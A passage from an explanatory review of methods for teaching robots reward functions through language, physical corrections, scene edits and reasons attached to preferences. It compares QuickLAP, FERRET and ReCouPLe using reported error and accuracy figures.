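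Using language only to mark the relevant feature would have been enough here, since weights of (-0.5, -1.0) also lead to B. This is the strict split, where language selects the features and demonstrations set the weights. Abi Nader and colleagues tested it as a separate method on a simulated arm avoiding a block and on four simulated roads. The table gives the error in the learned weights after rescaling them to a common size.

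| Setting | Push only | Words choose features, push sets weights | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Road: cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Road: cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Road: three lanes with a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Road: four lanes with several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

QuickLAP had the lowest error of the three in every setting. The abstract reports that it reduced error by over 70% compared with baselines such as learning from pushes alone, but it did so only on the first two roads. Error fell by 56% on the arm and by 23% and 35% on the busier roads. The result for the cone and puddle is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.109.

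These results are the most direct evidence against the strict split, but they have two weaknesses. First, larger steps may explain part of the gain. QuickLAP allows GPT-4o's proposed shift to be up to five times the change caused by the push, so the full method can move the weights much further in four corrections. Giving the strict split a higher learning rate would have tested this. Second, the simulated driver's true weights mostly match common sense, with 40 on avoiding cones and 3 on avoiding puddles in most scenes. A language model could guess that ordering without any evidence from the person, but it would have more trouble with someone whose preferences were unusual, such as a person who cared little about their laptop.

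A full set of demonstrations would also give the strict split more information about the weights. IRL adjusts the weights until they fit every demonstrated path, while each push here produces a single small update.

### Does telling work as well as showing?

A language-only version of QuickLAP used GPT-4o's proposed shifts and left the push out of the update. In simulation it did as well as the full method, with errors of 0.043 on the arm and 0.202 on the busiest road, compared with 0.044 and 0.206 for the full method.

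This version still depends on the push. GPT-4o's prompt includes the feature changes that the push caused and the weights after a physical update. When Abi Nader and colleagues removed this information, errors rose sharply because GPT-4o couldn't identify what "Careful!" or "Stay away!" referred to. The cap on shifts also depends on the push, and it is zero for any feature the push leaves unchanged. A person who moves the arm sideways while asking for the cup to stay level therefore changes nothing about the cup's tilt unless the push tilted the cup.

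In a study, 15 non-experts each taught a simulated car using pushes only, language only and both together. The combined method had significantly lower error than either alone, and participants ranked it highest. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than the push-only method, but not significantly easier to use. Language did worse than it had in simulation because people said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the robot's features. Pushes were also unreliable, and one participant steered the car towards an obstacle while telling it to stay away.

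This study comes closer than the others here to comparing telling with showing, but participants steered and spoke in every condition, and only the update rule differed. They had also watched the desired behaviour first. A proper comparison would have some people teach only with words and others only with demonstrations, for the same amount of time. The answer may vary from person to person. In their study of robots that ask about neglected features, Merker and colleagues concluded that no single kind of feedback works for everyone.

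### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

There are also alternatives to language for specifying features. FERRET, the scene-editing method from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, learns a feature from an edit by requiring the feature's value to fall as the edit proceeds, much as FERL does with a feature trace.

Its most reliable model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and properties such as "fragile". Moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left therefore gives the model the same input as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the right, so both kinds of movement can train the same feature. FERL's network takes the robot's state and the objects' absolute positions, and when trained on scene edits it learned only small patches of higher values over the laptop.

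The kind of preference determines which method suits it. Speed and posture are properties of the robot's motion, so a person has to show them by moving the arm rather than rearranging the desk. Scene edits suit preferences about objects, especially about how two objects relate. For example, a person can drag a cup on the desk to show that it should stay away from the laptop, whereas moving an empty gripper wouldn't change the distance between them. In a virtual scene, a person can also swap a full cup for an empty one.

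Scene edits can be ambiguous too, since dragging the laptop away from the arm may also bring it closer to the edge of the desk. Speech is better for categories, exceptions and things that aren't there, such as "anything electronic" or "only when the cup is full". It is worse for exact distances. ASQ's participants, for example, interpreted "distance to the laptop" in different ways.

An edit could also reveal a weight. Suppose the robot keeps to path A and the person slides the laptop away until A is as good as B was at the original desk. Someone who weights length and closeness equally stops when closeness has fallen to 0.6, but someone who weights closeness twice as much as length continues until it reaches 0.4. The FERRET paper leaves this use of edits to future work.

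### Giving a reason for a choice

Language can also help when the person chooses between two trajectories instead of demonstrating one. If the person always sits behind the laptop, choosing the trajectory that detours around both doesn't show whether the detour was meant to protect the person or the laptop, unless they add a reason such as "because it stays away from the laptop."

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method based on this idea. A language model converts the reason into a direction in the numerical space used to represent trajectories. ReCouPLe then splits each trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the choice. The strict version also pushes the two trajectories' remainders to be equal, so that only the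 first part can explain the choice.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still ranked the correct trajectory higher. After training on two tasks, accuracy at picking up the larger cube was 0.600 without reasons and 0.820 with them. In a separate pushing task that used camera images and had a misleading background colour, ordinary preference learning scored 0.233, worse than guessing, and the looser version of ReCouPLe scored 0.793.

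The reasons help mainly because of how ReCouPLe uses them. A simpler method that used the same reasons as an extra training target scored only 0.620 on the picking task. Removing the term that controls the remainder lowered ReCouPLe's average accuracy over both tasks from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.71 of the method without reasons. Like that term, Masked IRL's penalty discourages the reward from depending on anything the words leave out.

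People wouldn't have to explain every choice. Accuracy on the picking task was still 0.783 when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. But software generated all the reasons, and the cube tests used only one, "the cube is larger", which was always correct. People's reasons will sometimes be incomplete or wrong.

Incomplete reasons are a particular problem for the strict version. A person who picks B over A because of the laptop may still dislike the extra length, but making the remainder equal for both paths pushes the weight on length towards zero, so the robot learns to take C. The looser version only requires the stated reason to count for more than the rest, so the robot can still learn a penalty on length. It did better than the strict version in the tests with misleading backgrounds, where the reasons varied from pair to pair.

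The robot can also use language to explain things to the person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot find the features that its teaching data covered poorly, ask the person to choose between trajectories that differ on those features, and explain what to look for. In simulation, targeting the questions improved results by up to 30.8% over standard methods when the robot could ask only a few. In their user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. This is stronger evidence that explanations help than their earlier study, where most of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations.

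### How much is one sentence worth?

If language can carry information about weights, the robot has to decide how much to trust it. For known features, Mehta and Losey describe a standard way to combine demonstrations, corrections and choices, which is to multiply the probabilities that a given set of weights assigns to each piece of evidence. The probability of a sentence under those weights could be another factor in the product.

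If the robot treats "even further from the laptop" as a single choice of C over B and adds it to the ten demonstrations, the fitted weights change from (-5.2, -5.2) to about (-3.8, -4.4), and the predicted probability of C rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The robot still takes B. The person would have to repeat the request eight times before the robot took C, although most people would expect to say it once. The strict split is worse, because repeating the request would never help.

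QuickLAP instead uses GPT-4o's confidence score to set how much a sentence counts. One clear sentence can then outweigh a push, but the method works only if the score is accurate, and Abi Nader and colleagues call the calibration of language models an open challenge. A newer model would probably rate the specificity of a sentence more accurately, but "even further" would still leave unclear whether the person wants another five centimetres or the widest detour available.

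The strict split therefore makes most sense when the robot has several full demonstrations from varied scenes, especially if the person's trade-offs are unusual. The demonstrations are then a better guide to the weights than a language model's guess, and keeping the two sources apart makes mistakes easier to trace. Joint inference is better when the robot has only a push or two to learn from, or when its features are already right and the person is talking about amounts. If the person says "even further", the robot could treat that as evidence that the weight on closeness should increase, then show them path C and ask whether that is what they meant.
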